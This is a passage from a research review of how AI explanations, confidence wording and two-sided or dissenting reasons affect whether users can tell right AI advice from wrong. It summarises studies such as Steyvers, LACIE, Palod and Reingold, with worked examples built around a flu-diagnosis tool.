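The table shows calibration error in percentage points and discrimination, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50% for discrimination.

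| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | Users, ordinary explanations | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 75.1% | 58.9% | 69.4% |
| PaLM2, calibration error | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| PaLM2, discrimination | 74.6% | 60.2% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, discrimination | 78.1% | 59.3% | 68.9% |

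With ordinary explanations, users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated them fairly well. Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed about 65% of this gap between users and model for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM2 and 51% for GPT-4o mini. It also closed 71% of the gap in calibration error for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM2. With GPT-4o mini, which was somewhat underconfident, users ended up better calibrated than the model.

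These figures are probably a little too favorable, because the researchers chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination was 64.9% and calibration error was 20.3 points, both still better than with ordinary explanations. A third experiment, in which 81 people read rewritten versions of the ordinary explanations, gave similar results to the second.

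The choice of questions may also have exaggerated users' overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from all levels of model confidence, so many were hard. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of them correctly, compared with 85% in a larger sample. Participants who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident for that reason alone. This affects the discrimination results less, because they depend on how users ranked the answers.

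Wording strongly affected participants' confidence even in the second experiment, where it was unrelated to the model's confidence. A designer could therefore use the same phrases to make people trust a bad model. The phrase "I am sure" justifies trust only if the tool reserves it for answers that are very likely to be right.

### Longer explanations raise confidence

The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest versions, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Across the three models, participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident when there was no reasoning. But the longer text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with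 none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A long explanation can therefore undo the effect of cautious wording. If the flu tool starts with "I am not sure" but then gives a long argument for flu, the argument may restore the user's confidence. The designer should at least make sure that uncertain diagnoses don't get longer explanations than confident ones.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons why ordinary explanations sound too sure. People who rate replies during training may prefer long, detailed ones, so models learn to write them. A model that has already committed to an answer may also produce text that supports it.

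Better-calibrated confidence did not lead to more correct answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. As in Zhang and colleagues' income experiments, participants could recognize a doubtful answer but seldom knew a better one. A doctor is in a stronger position, because a message such as "I am not sure that this is flu" can be a reason to order a test.

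### Training a model to sound as sure as it should

Rewording requires at least two requests to the model, one for the answer and its probability and another for the explanation. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, instead trained models to produce suitable wording. They created the training data by simulating a conversation. A "speaker", the language model Mistral-7B, wrote ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a program checked whether the answers were right. A "listener", also Mistral-7B, gave a probability of accepting each reply. The researchers blanked out the answer so that this probability would depend on how sure the reply sounded. Replies with a probability above 66%, the median, counted as accepted.

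They then ranked the possible outcomes.

| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Best | Middle |
| Wrong answer | Worst | Best |

They used this ranking to build about 14,000 pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same question. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. This teaches the model to sound sure when it is right and unsure when it is wrong.

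In the ranking, accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. This order would suit the flu tool's "no flu" recommendations if missing a case is the worse error. For "flu" recommendations, the designer might swap the middle and worst outcomes.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. Training with the simulated listener raised discrimination by an average of 20.7 percentage points over the untrained base models and lowered calibration error by 7.8 points. The researchers then asked five people to accept or reject Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions. They left out of the analysis any questions whose answers the participants already knew.

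| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies analyzed | 79 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers after training, and almost as many right ones. If all the remaining replies were wrong answers that people rejected, the acceptance rate fell from 76% to 41% for wrong answers and from 84% to 81% for right ones. *d′*, which measures how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones, would have risen from about 0.27 to 1.10, so the training seems to have done much more than make people more suspicious of every answer.

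But with five people and 37 right answers in each condition, the test could easily have missed a modest drop in acceptance of right answers. The simulated listener accepted 76% of Mistral-7B's right answers before training and 55% afterwards. In that test, the trained model gave no answer to 25% of questions, up from less than 1%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model not answering when it is unsure, which is useful but different from wording an answer well.

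The training also changed how the model expressed certainty. One correct reply about the date of the attack on Pearl Harbor gave 100% confidence and the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people might find this tone annoying. Training against a model of the user can also reward explanations that persuade that model, whether or not they inform a real person.

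The models in this test are several generations old, so the 47% figure is weak evidence of how much current models would gain. *ConfTuner* (2025) proposes another training method and criticizes LACIE for relying on a model's inaccurate judgment of which replies sound confident. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) turns various kinds of confidence estimate into wording and reports better calibration than prompting alone, but still calls the calibration of language "largely unsolved".

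### Warnings that make users reject good advice too

Making a reply look less certain can reduce overreliance without helping users tell good advice from bad. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three changes to advice from GPT-4o on 400 people. One added the same reminder to every reply, telling users to verify the information. Another highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. The third kept the reasoning but removed the final answer, so that users had to work it out. Only the highlighting used the model's probabilities, and none of the changes adjusted the wording to its confidence.

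Participants answered two logical reasoning questions from the law school admission test before and after seeing the advice, which was right half the time. The first two columns below show how often participants adopted advice that contradicted their first answer. The last column gives *d′*, calculated from these rates.

| Version | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
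| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Final answer removed | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting reduced the adoption of wrong advice by 18 percentage points, but it also seemed to reduce the adoption of right advice by 14. Participants mostly became more reluctant to accept advice of either kind. Highlighting was also the only version in which they gained significantly more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the advice than after right ones.

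Highlighting's weak effect on discrimination may be due to its use of word probabilities, since a low probability for a word doesn't mean that the statement is doubtful. If a model could equally well write that a patient is "tired", "exhausted" or "fatigued", each word may get a low probability even when the model is certain about the symptom. Matching the wording to the probability of the whole answer avoids this problem.

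The plain reminder did best, although it was the same for right and wrong advice. It may have prompted people to check the reasoning. However, its advantage was only just significant (p = .04) and did not appear in a second task, in which people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues also expect users to start ignoring a warning they see every time.

### Tone, persuasion and scrutiny

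A confident tone can make people less likely to notice flaws in an explanation without making them report more trust. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked each of 800 people to judge one example of a model's reasoning about whether the behavior in an illustrated situation was morally acceptable. Some examples were sound, while others left out a necessary step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail. The researchers varied the tone with words such as "might" or "definitely".

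| Tone | Errors detected | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People detected significantly fewer errors when the tone was confident than when it was neutral, but tone had no detectable effect on agreement or trust. They noticed missing steps least often, detecting 39% of them, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details.

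Tone had little effect on agreement in Park and colleagues' study, whereas wording strongly affected confidence in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that the explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments opened with an explicit statement about the answer, which is harder to overlook than a "might" in the middle of an argument. People also have their own moral views, while most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants knew little about the exam subjects. Park and colleagues' participants also saw only one tone, so they had nothing to compare it with. It would be sensible for the flu tool to state the model's confidence in the first sentence and to show doctors examples of each phrase before they start.

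Removing persuasive language from an explanation doesn't make its effect neutral. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted incomes or students' exam results with help from GPT-4o. Participants saw either the model's prediction alone or the prediction with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right.

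In the study by Marusich and colleagues, explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = .44). People followed the model significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = .03), and extremely persuasive explanations seemed to increase reliance less than milder ones did. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Even neutral explanations can therefore increase acceptance bias. The study did not adjust tone to the model's confidence, so its results are not evidence against doing so. But they suggest that designers should compare explanations worded to match the model's confidence with the prediction alone, as well as with ordinary explanations.

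### Giving the reason for the doubt

"I am not sure" doesn't tell a doctor what to check. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a method called CLUE that explains why a language model is unsure about a claim. It measures the model's uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>* for the possible verdicts:

$$u=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

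The entropy is zero when one verdict has all the probability and highest when all verdicts are equally likely. CLUE then finds related passages in the claim and the evidence using the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model links different words. A second language model labels each pair of passages as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The first model receives the three most important pairs and explains how they affect its certainty.

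To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted random words into the text and checked whether explanations mentioned the words that changed the model's uncertainty most. With ordinary prompting, the correlation between a word's effect and its mention was slightly negative, between −0.13 and −0.03, so the explanations tended to mention words that mattered less. For one of the models, CLUE raised the correlation from −0.08 to 0.10 on claims from fact-checking websites. That is an improvement, but the correlation is still weak, so a reader can't assume that CLUE's reasons are the main causes of the model's doubt.

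In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared CLUE's explanations of uncertainty with ordinary ones that justified the verdict. They expected CLUE's explanations to reduce overreliance. For each of eight claims, 208 people decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The AI was right about half of the claims.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | *d′* |
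|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on reliance (p = .164), and discrimination (*d′*, calculated here from the group averages) was almost the same in all three groups. The small differences between groups look more like changes in acceptance bias than in discrimination.

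However, every group also saw a certainty score and could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. People used the verdict 63% of the time when the score was high and 47% when it was low. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. People may have learned enough from the score and the documents for the explanations to make little difference. The study therefore doesn't show how explanations of uncertainty would work for users who have no other information.

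The quality of the explanations may also have mattered. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI correctly rejected the claim, citing a fact-check that debunked a quotation making it. But the explanation then listed the debunked quotation as evidence that agreed with the claim and so reduced the AI's certainty. Some participants who saw explanations of uncertainty found them contradictory and confusing.

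The certainty score was hard to interpret. For the windmill claim it was 31%, even though the AI had picked the likelier of two verdicts. The score was based on entropy, so it was not the probability that the verdict was right. If certainty were one minus the entropy in bits, for example, a verdict with a probability of 81.5% would get a score of 31%. A flu tool that showed such a score could make a diagnosis that is probably right look as if it is probably wrong.

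This experiment also appears as a chapter in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the thesis is not independent evidence. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the documents less. This is worrying because the people most inclined to accept a wrong verdict were also less likely to use the evidence against it.

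### When the model is confidently wrong

Matched wording can only warn users about mistakes the model makes with low confidence. If the flu tool is 95% confident but wrong about a patient, its explanation will include the words "I am sure", which makes the mistake more convincing.

Suppose the tool is right about 80 of 100 patients, and half of its recommendations come with high confidence. With ordinary explanations, doctors accept 80% of all recommendations. With matched wording, they accept 95% of those that begin with "I am sure" and 50% of those that begin with "I am not sure". The effect of matched wording depends on how many of the 20 mistakes come with high confidence.

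| | 4 confident mistakes | 10 confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Confident mistakes followed, ordinary wording | 3.2 | 8 |
| Confident mistakes followed, matched wording | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| All wrong advice followed, matched wording (of 20) | 11.8 | 14.5 |
| Right advice followed, matched wording (of 80) | 60.7 | 58 |

With ordinary wording, doctors would follow 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 64 of the 80 right ones, making 68 correct decisions. If the model is highly confident in only four of the wrong recommendations, matched wording would lead doctors to follow about four fewer wrong recommendations and about three fewer right ones, so they would make 68.9 correct decisions. If the model is highly confident in ten of the wrong recommendations, doctors given matched wording would follow 72.5% of both right and wrong recommendations, so *d′* would be zero and they would make 63.5 correct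 decisions.

Correcting the probabilities helps if the model is overconfident in general. In the second case, the designer would find that high-confidence recommendations were right only 80% of the time and stop using "I am sure" for them. But the correction can't identify individual mistakes, because the right and wrong recommendations in the group have the same confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model gives the wrong recommendation for about one in twenty patients when its confidence is 95%.

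Calibration can also fail after the designer has checked it. If a new strain of flu causes different symptoms, the model may become less accurate while its confidence stays high. The wording of its explanations would stay the same, so doctors would trust the model more than they should.

The designer can limit the damage from high-confidence mistakes by counting them separately, repeating the check on recent patients, and withholding "I am sure" for groups with too few past cases. To catch the mistakes that remain, doctors need information that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, such as a test result they can check or the reasons against flu.

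## Presenting reasons for and against a recommendation

To get a written explanation, designers usually give a language model the recommendation and ask for reasons that support it. If the flu tool recommends a diagnosis of flu, the model cites the sneezing and the headache, and it can do this just as easily for a patient who only has a cold. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, for example, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) told a model to explain "why this predicted answer is correct", even when the answer was wrong. Feature-attribution displays can be one-sided too, because many designers highlight only the evidence for the predicted answer.

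A reason for flu is informative only if it would be harder to find when the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose the flu tool is right 80% of the time, and a language model can write a convincing case for 95% of its right recommendations and 85% of its wrong ones. After reading a convincing case, a doctor should barely change their estimate of the probability that the tool is right:

$$\frac{0.80\times0.95}{0.80\times0.95+0.20\times0.85}\approx0.82$$

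Now suppose the model also writes a case against each recommendation, and that this case is convincing for 30% of right recommendations and 70% of wrong ones. A convincing case against should lower the doctor's estimate that the recommendation is right to 63%, and an unconvincing one should raise it to 90%. But if the case against is convincing for 70% of both right and wrong recommendations, it contains no information about which are right. Doctors who took it seriously would accept less advice without getting better at spotting mistakes.

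The other side can come from several places.

| Source of the other side | What a doctor might see |
|---|---|
| The same model's second most likely answer | Symptoms that point away from flu, in a different color |
| A second model that disagrees | "Another model predicts no flu", with that model's reasons |
| Separate assessments of different data | "The symptoms suggest flu, but the blood test does not" |
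| A language model told to argue both ways | One paragraph for flu and one against |
| A prediction of the user's own answer | Why flu is likelier than the cold that most doctors would suspect |

### Explaining the second most likely answer

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues began with a pilot test in which 150 crowd workers judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the model's prediction and its confidence. One third also saw highlights on the words that supported the prediction, and another third saw the same highlights plus others, in a second color, on the words that supported the opposite answer.

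Neither one-sided nor two-sided highlights significantly changed overall accuracy. One-sided highlights made people slightly more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Two-sided highlights had a similar but weaker effect, but people did better overall with one-sided highlights. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the second color made people consider the alternative. With one-sided highlights, a participant could read a highlighted first sentence full of praise and miss a negative ending.

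Bansal and colleagues created adaptive explanations, which explain only the predicted answer when the model is confident and the top two answers when it is not. In the main study, 1,626 people worked on beer reviews, book reviews or questions from the Law School Admission Test. The researchers chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people.

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone in every condition, but no explanation, including the adaptive one, was significantly better than showing the model's confidence. The evidence that the adaptive explanation moved people's agreement with the model in the right direction was only suggestive. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the law school questions and also found no significant benefit from the adaptive explanation.

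One possible reason is that an adaptive explanation can help users tell right advice from wrong even if they learn nothing from the reasons it gives. Suppose doctors accept 90% of recommendations with a one-sided explanation and 60% with a two-sided one, whether or not the tool is right. Suppose also that 50 of 100 patients get two-sided explanations because the model's confidence is low, and that these patients include 16 of the tool's 20 mistakes. Doctors will then accept 77% of right advice and 66% of wrong advice. Their *d′* of about 0.33 comes entirely from the model's confidence. Participants who can already see that confidence, as those in Bansal and colleagues' study could, may gain little more from an explanation that varies with it.

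### Reasons from a second model

A second model can supply an argument against the recommendation that doesn't depend on the first model's reasoning. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) consider two models, *f* and *g*, that make different predictions for the same case. They call the explanation of *g*'s prediction a dissenting explanation for *f*'s. They compare the user to a judge who hears both sides in court.

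They tested this on hotel reviews, which participants had to classify as real or deceptive. The main model was 87% accurate and the second model 79%. The researchers chose 20 reviews on which the two disagreed, including eight that the main model got wrong. They then randomly assigned 178 people to one of four displays:

- the main model's prediction alone
- the prediction with LIME highlights on the words that supported it
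- the same prediction and highlights, followed by the second model's opposite prediction and its highlights
- the prediction with highlights on the words for and against it, all from the main model

Participants who saw the second model's dissent followed wrong predictions significantly less often than those who saw only one-sided highlights (p < .001). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues argue that if the dissent had merely made people reject good advice, accuracy would have dropped.

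But if accuracy stayed the same, people must have rejected more correct predictions too. With 12 correct predictions and 8 wrong ones, if acceptance of the wrong ones falls by 15 percentage points, acceptance of the correct ones has to fall by 10 percentage points to leave accuracy unchanged.

Reingold and colleagues also had 45 people classify the reviews without any help. These people were right 61% of the time, about as often as participants with any of the displays. Agreement with the main model, measured by Cohen's κ (zero for chance agreement, one for perfect agreement), was 0.34 with one-sided highlights and 0.115 for people who never saw the model's predictions. If "real" and "deceptive" answers were about equally common, this means agreement on 67% and 56% of the reviews. With dissenting explanations, agreement was similar to that of the unaided group, and the answers differed significantly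 from theirs on only one review. The dissent seems to have largely canceled the model's influence, so removing the tool might have had much the same effect.

Showing both sides from the main model led to significantly more overreliance than showing the second model's dissent (p = .009). Reingold and colleagues conclude that dissent did not help simply by adding information. However, only the dissent group read that another model had reached the opposite verdict. No group saw that verdict without the highlighted words, so the experiment can't show whether those reasons mattered.

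### When disagreement is a warning

The existence of a dissenting model can itself be useful information. Reingold and colleagues trained several second models and reported how often they disagreed with the main one and how many of its mistakes they corrected. The following approximate counts are calculated from their percentages for 320 test reviews, averaged over repeated training runs.

| How the second model was trained | Its accuracy | Disagreements | Main model wrong in these cases |
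|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 88.9% | 28 | 15 (55%) |
| With a penalty for agreeing with the main model | 80.7% | 53 | 14 (26%) |

The main model made 38 mistakes on these reviews. It was wrong only about 8% of the time when the normally trained second model agreed with it, so disagreement between the two was a strong warning of a mistake. In another set of runs with normal training, the main model was wrong in about 39% of disagreements, still far above its usual error rate.

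The penalty produces dissent for more cases, but most of the additional dissent is mistaken. Reingold and colleagues also describe how to produce a dissenting model for nearly any single case. One way is to add the case to the training data with the opposite label and train on fewer other examples, so that the case has more influence. With 320 training reviews, this reversed the prediction 91% of the time, and the new model was still 84% accurate overall. A designer could use this method to give every doctor an opposing view for almost every patient, but the doctor would then learn nothing from the disagreement itself, only from the quality of the model's reasons.

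The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, from November 2026, tested how people react to agreement and conflict between an AI's judgments when neither indicates whether its advice is right. GPT-5.1 made three judgments of whether each car's asking price was reasonable, based on the photographs, the specifications, and both together. All 240 participants saw the combined advice, and half also saw the two separate judgments. The researchers picked the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate judgments agreed.

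| Separate judgments | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree, hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% | 0.23 |
| Agree, shown | 80.0% | 75.0% | 0.17 |
| Conflict, hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% | 0.39 |
| Conflict, shown | 69.4% | 53.3% | 0.42 |

When participants could see that the two judgments agreed, they followed more advice of both kinds. Seeing a conflict made almost no difference. People may have treated the agreement as independent confirmation, although both judgments came from the same model and could share its errors.

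The researchers describe the conflict as a signal that participants did not use, but ignoring it was reasonable in this experiment because a conflict did not make the combined advice less likely to be right. Participants also received no feedback that could have taught them what a conflict meant. When the display included explanations, each separate explanation covered only its own kind of data, and the researchers had banned language about conflict from the combined one. As a result, no participant read why the photographs and the specifications conflicted.

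The paper suggests showing the separate judgments only when they conflict, which would avoid the unwarranted boost from agreement. Before doing this in the flu tool, the designer should check whether the tool was wrong more often for past patients whose symptoms and blood test conflicted.

### One language model arguing both sides

A language model can write both sides. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this for fact-checking in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They split 80 crowd workers into five groups of 16, and each worker judged 20 claims. Half the claims were false, and all came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool readers. ChatGPT received ten Wikipedia passages about each claim. For the one-sided version, it gave a verdict and explained it. For the two-sided version, it wrote one paragraph on why the claim was true and another on why it was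 false, and participants saw both without a verdict.

The table shows accuracy for three of the groups, split by whether ChatGPT's one-sided verdict was right. The *d′* calculation counts any answer that matched this verdict as acceptance, even for the groups that did not see it.

| What participants saw | Accuracy, verdict right | Accuracy, verdict wrong | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
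| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |

Participants were about as accurate overall with one-sided explanations (74%) as with the passages (73%), and they took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanations instead of 2.5 with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

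In Si and colleagues' study, two-sided explanations significantly reduced this overreliance, but overall accuracy was no better than with the passages. The two-sided version also left out the verdict, so some of the reduction may have come from having no recommendation to follow. With 16 people per group, the study could also have been too small to detect moderate differences in accuracy.

In one of their examples, a model had to argue against a true claim, that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Its paragraph cited proposals for future missions as evidence that more than one spacecraft had been there. It also treated Neptune's 14 known moons as a contradiction of "more than 13". Bad arguments like these can help careful readers, who notice that the case against the claim is weak, but a reader in a hurry may see only two confidently written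 paragraphs and conclude that the evidence is balanced.

### Two-sided explanations and reasoning traces

Palod and colleagues (May 2026) make the strongest claim for two-sided explanations. Their participants were high school graduates who judged an AI's answers to problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers wanted people who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems themselves, so that any improvement would have to come from the explanation.

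Each of the five groups had 25 people, and everyone judged eight answers, of which four were right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random for each person. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. One group saw only the answer, and the others also saw one of the following:

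- the full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace by another model
- a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, written afterwards by a third model
- a two-sided explanation from that third model, with up to 250 words of reasons why the answer might be correct and up to 250 words of reasons why it might not

The acceptance rates below are from the paper, and discrimination (*d′*) and acceptance bias (*c*) are calculated from them.

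| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well with two-sided explanations (discrimination of 0.54) as with traces (0.57), and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only two-sided explanations improved this ability, while traces and one-sided explanations were persuasive but not informative. The two groups differed in acceptance bias. People who saw traces accepted more right and wrong answers, whereas people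 who saw two-sided explanations were about as willing to accept answers as those who saw no explanation.

People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with either the two-sided version or the summaries than with the answer alone, although the paper describes this as true only of the two-sided version. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, so it is misleading to say that they increased acceptance regardless of correctness.

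Palod and colleagues mainly measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 40.9% with two-sided explanations, 41.9% with traces and 47.3% with the answer alone. They claim that only two-sided explanations reduced false trust compared with the answer alone, but all four kinds of explanation did.

The sample is too small to rank the explanations. Each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, and the paper reports no significance tests for the comparisons. Assuming the judgments are independent, the 95% interval for the difference in *d′* between two-sided explanations and traces runs from about −0.54 to +0.47. Even the improvement in *d′* over the answer alone, 0.38, has an interval of about −0.12 to +0.88. The difference in acceptance bias between two-sided explanations and traces could also be due to chance (p ≈ .13). Since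 each person made several judgments, the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

If the estimates are right, the better choice depends on how accurate the AI is and how harmful each kind of error is. Half of the answers in the study were wrong, so being less willing to accept them did not reduce overall accuracy. At the study's acceptance rates, doctors using a flu tool that is right for 80 of 100 patients would make about 69 correct decisions with traces and 65 with two-sided explanations. Two-sided explanations would do less harm only if following wrong advice were more than about four times as bad as rejecting right advice.

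Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether they knew how to solve each problem. When people thought they might solve it with more time, accuracy was highest with two-sided explanations (64.0%), followed by traces (61.7%) and the answer alone (47.4%). When people said they could not solve the problem, they did slightly better with traces (58.9%) than with two-sided explanations (56.7%). When they said they knew the answer immediately, they were right 80.0% of the time with the answer alone and 61.5% with two-sided explanations. Reasons against an answer might make knowledgeable people doubt what they know, but few judgments came from people who said they knew the answer immediately.

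Participants were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. In 83.0% of cases, they said that a one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written the explanation after seeing the answer. The figures were 72.4% for two-sided explanations and 56.5% for traces. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% when they did not find it helpful.

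Weak counterarguments may have limited what people could learn. In the paper's example, the AI had correctly evaluated an integral. The case against its answer listed mistakes that someone could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step, but didn't identify any in the solution. A model can write this kind of objection to almost any answer. For a flu diagnosis, the equivalent would be "the symptoms might have another cause", which is much less useful than saying that the patient's flu test was negative.

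### Contrasting the recommendation with the user's likely answer

An explanation can discuss two options and still support only one. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) describes explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one the user is likely to make. For example, if a doctor suspects a cold and the AI suggests flu, the doctor needs only the facts that make flu more likely than a cold, not a list of everything that points to flu.

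Their experiment involved choosing the best of seven exercises for fictional people. The method has four steps:

1. The task model picks an exercise.
2. A model trained on other people's unaided choices predicts what a typical person would pick instead.
3. A comparison finds the respects in which the two exercises differ in suitability, such as intensity or the person's goals.
4. GPT-4 turns these differences into text.

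To make the comparison, the method scores each exercise on every feature. If **g** describes how well an exercise fits the person and **w** holds the weights learned from an exercise expert, the difference is

$$\Delta=\mathbf w\circ\mathbf g(\text{AI's choice})-\mathbf w\circ\mathbf g(\text{predicted human choice})$$

where ∘ means multiplying feature by feature. Positive entries favor the AI's choice and negative ones favor the alternative. In one case, a 62-year-old woman wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The explanation acknowledged that resistance training, the likely human choice, may be better for building muscle, but recommended pilates because it does more for flexibility.

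Buçinca and colleagues analyzed data from 628 people. Participants made five choices alone, 14 with help from a simulated AI, and five more alone. The AI gave the best answer about 71% of the time.

| Help during the 14 middle choices | Correct choices afterwards | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
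| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with the predicted choice than from one-sided explanations (p = .02), and their accuracy while using the AI was about the same (56% and 58%). But they followed wrong advice equally often with both.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to the way they simulated mistakes. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the wrong exercise that people were most likely to choose, and the explanation contrasted it with the next most likely wrong one. Even participants who compared the two carefully would not have found the right answer. This setup also makes the overreliance figures hard to interpret, because people would often have chosen the same wrong answer without the AI.

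The explanations also always concluded that the AI's option was better, even when they mentioned an advantage of the alternative. For participants who chose before seeing the advice, they gave reasons against the participant's own choice whenever it differed from the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that this made wrong advice more persuasive and canceled the usual benefit of choosing first. A designer who wants to reduce overreliance would have to allow the comparison to favor the alternative. The gain in learning might still help people recognize wrong advice later, but the experiment tested their later choices only without AI.

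### When the second side only lowers acceptance

If two-sided text makes doctors more reluctant without helping them spot mistakes, they will follow less of the tool's advice, whether it is right or wrong, and *d′* will stay the same while *c* rises. The table compares this with a real improvement, for a flu tool that is right for 80 of 100 patients.

| Explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | *d′* | *c* | Correct decisions (of 100) |
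|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | −0.90 | 78 |
| Two-sided, only lowers acceptance | 80% | 53% | 0.76 | −0.46 | 73 |
| Two-sided, improves discrimination | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 | 76 |

A designer who measured only overreliance would count the drop from 70% to 53% as a success. In this example, lower acceptance alone still reduces total harm if following wrong advice is more than about 2.4 times as bad as rejecting correct advice. But a plain warning that made doctors equally reluctant would work just as well, and they could read it faster.

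The designer can test whether the specific reasons against flu matter by replacing them with a general warning that the diagnosis may be wrong. If the warning lowers acceptance of both right and wrong advice by as much as the reasons did, the reasons add nothing beyond the warning's effect.

The designer can also have experts rate the strength of the counterarguments for past patients without telling them the true diagnoses. If the ratings are no higher for wrong recommendations than for right ones, the counterarguments give doctors little help in telling the two apart, and the designer needs a better source of counterarguments. If the ratings are higher for wrong recommendations, but doctors reject advice equally often after weak and strong counterarguments, doctors aren't using the information they have been given.

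## Choosing content the user lacks or can check

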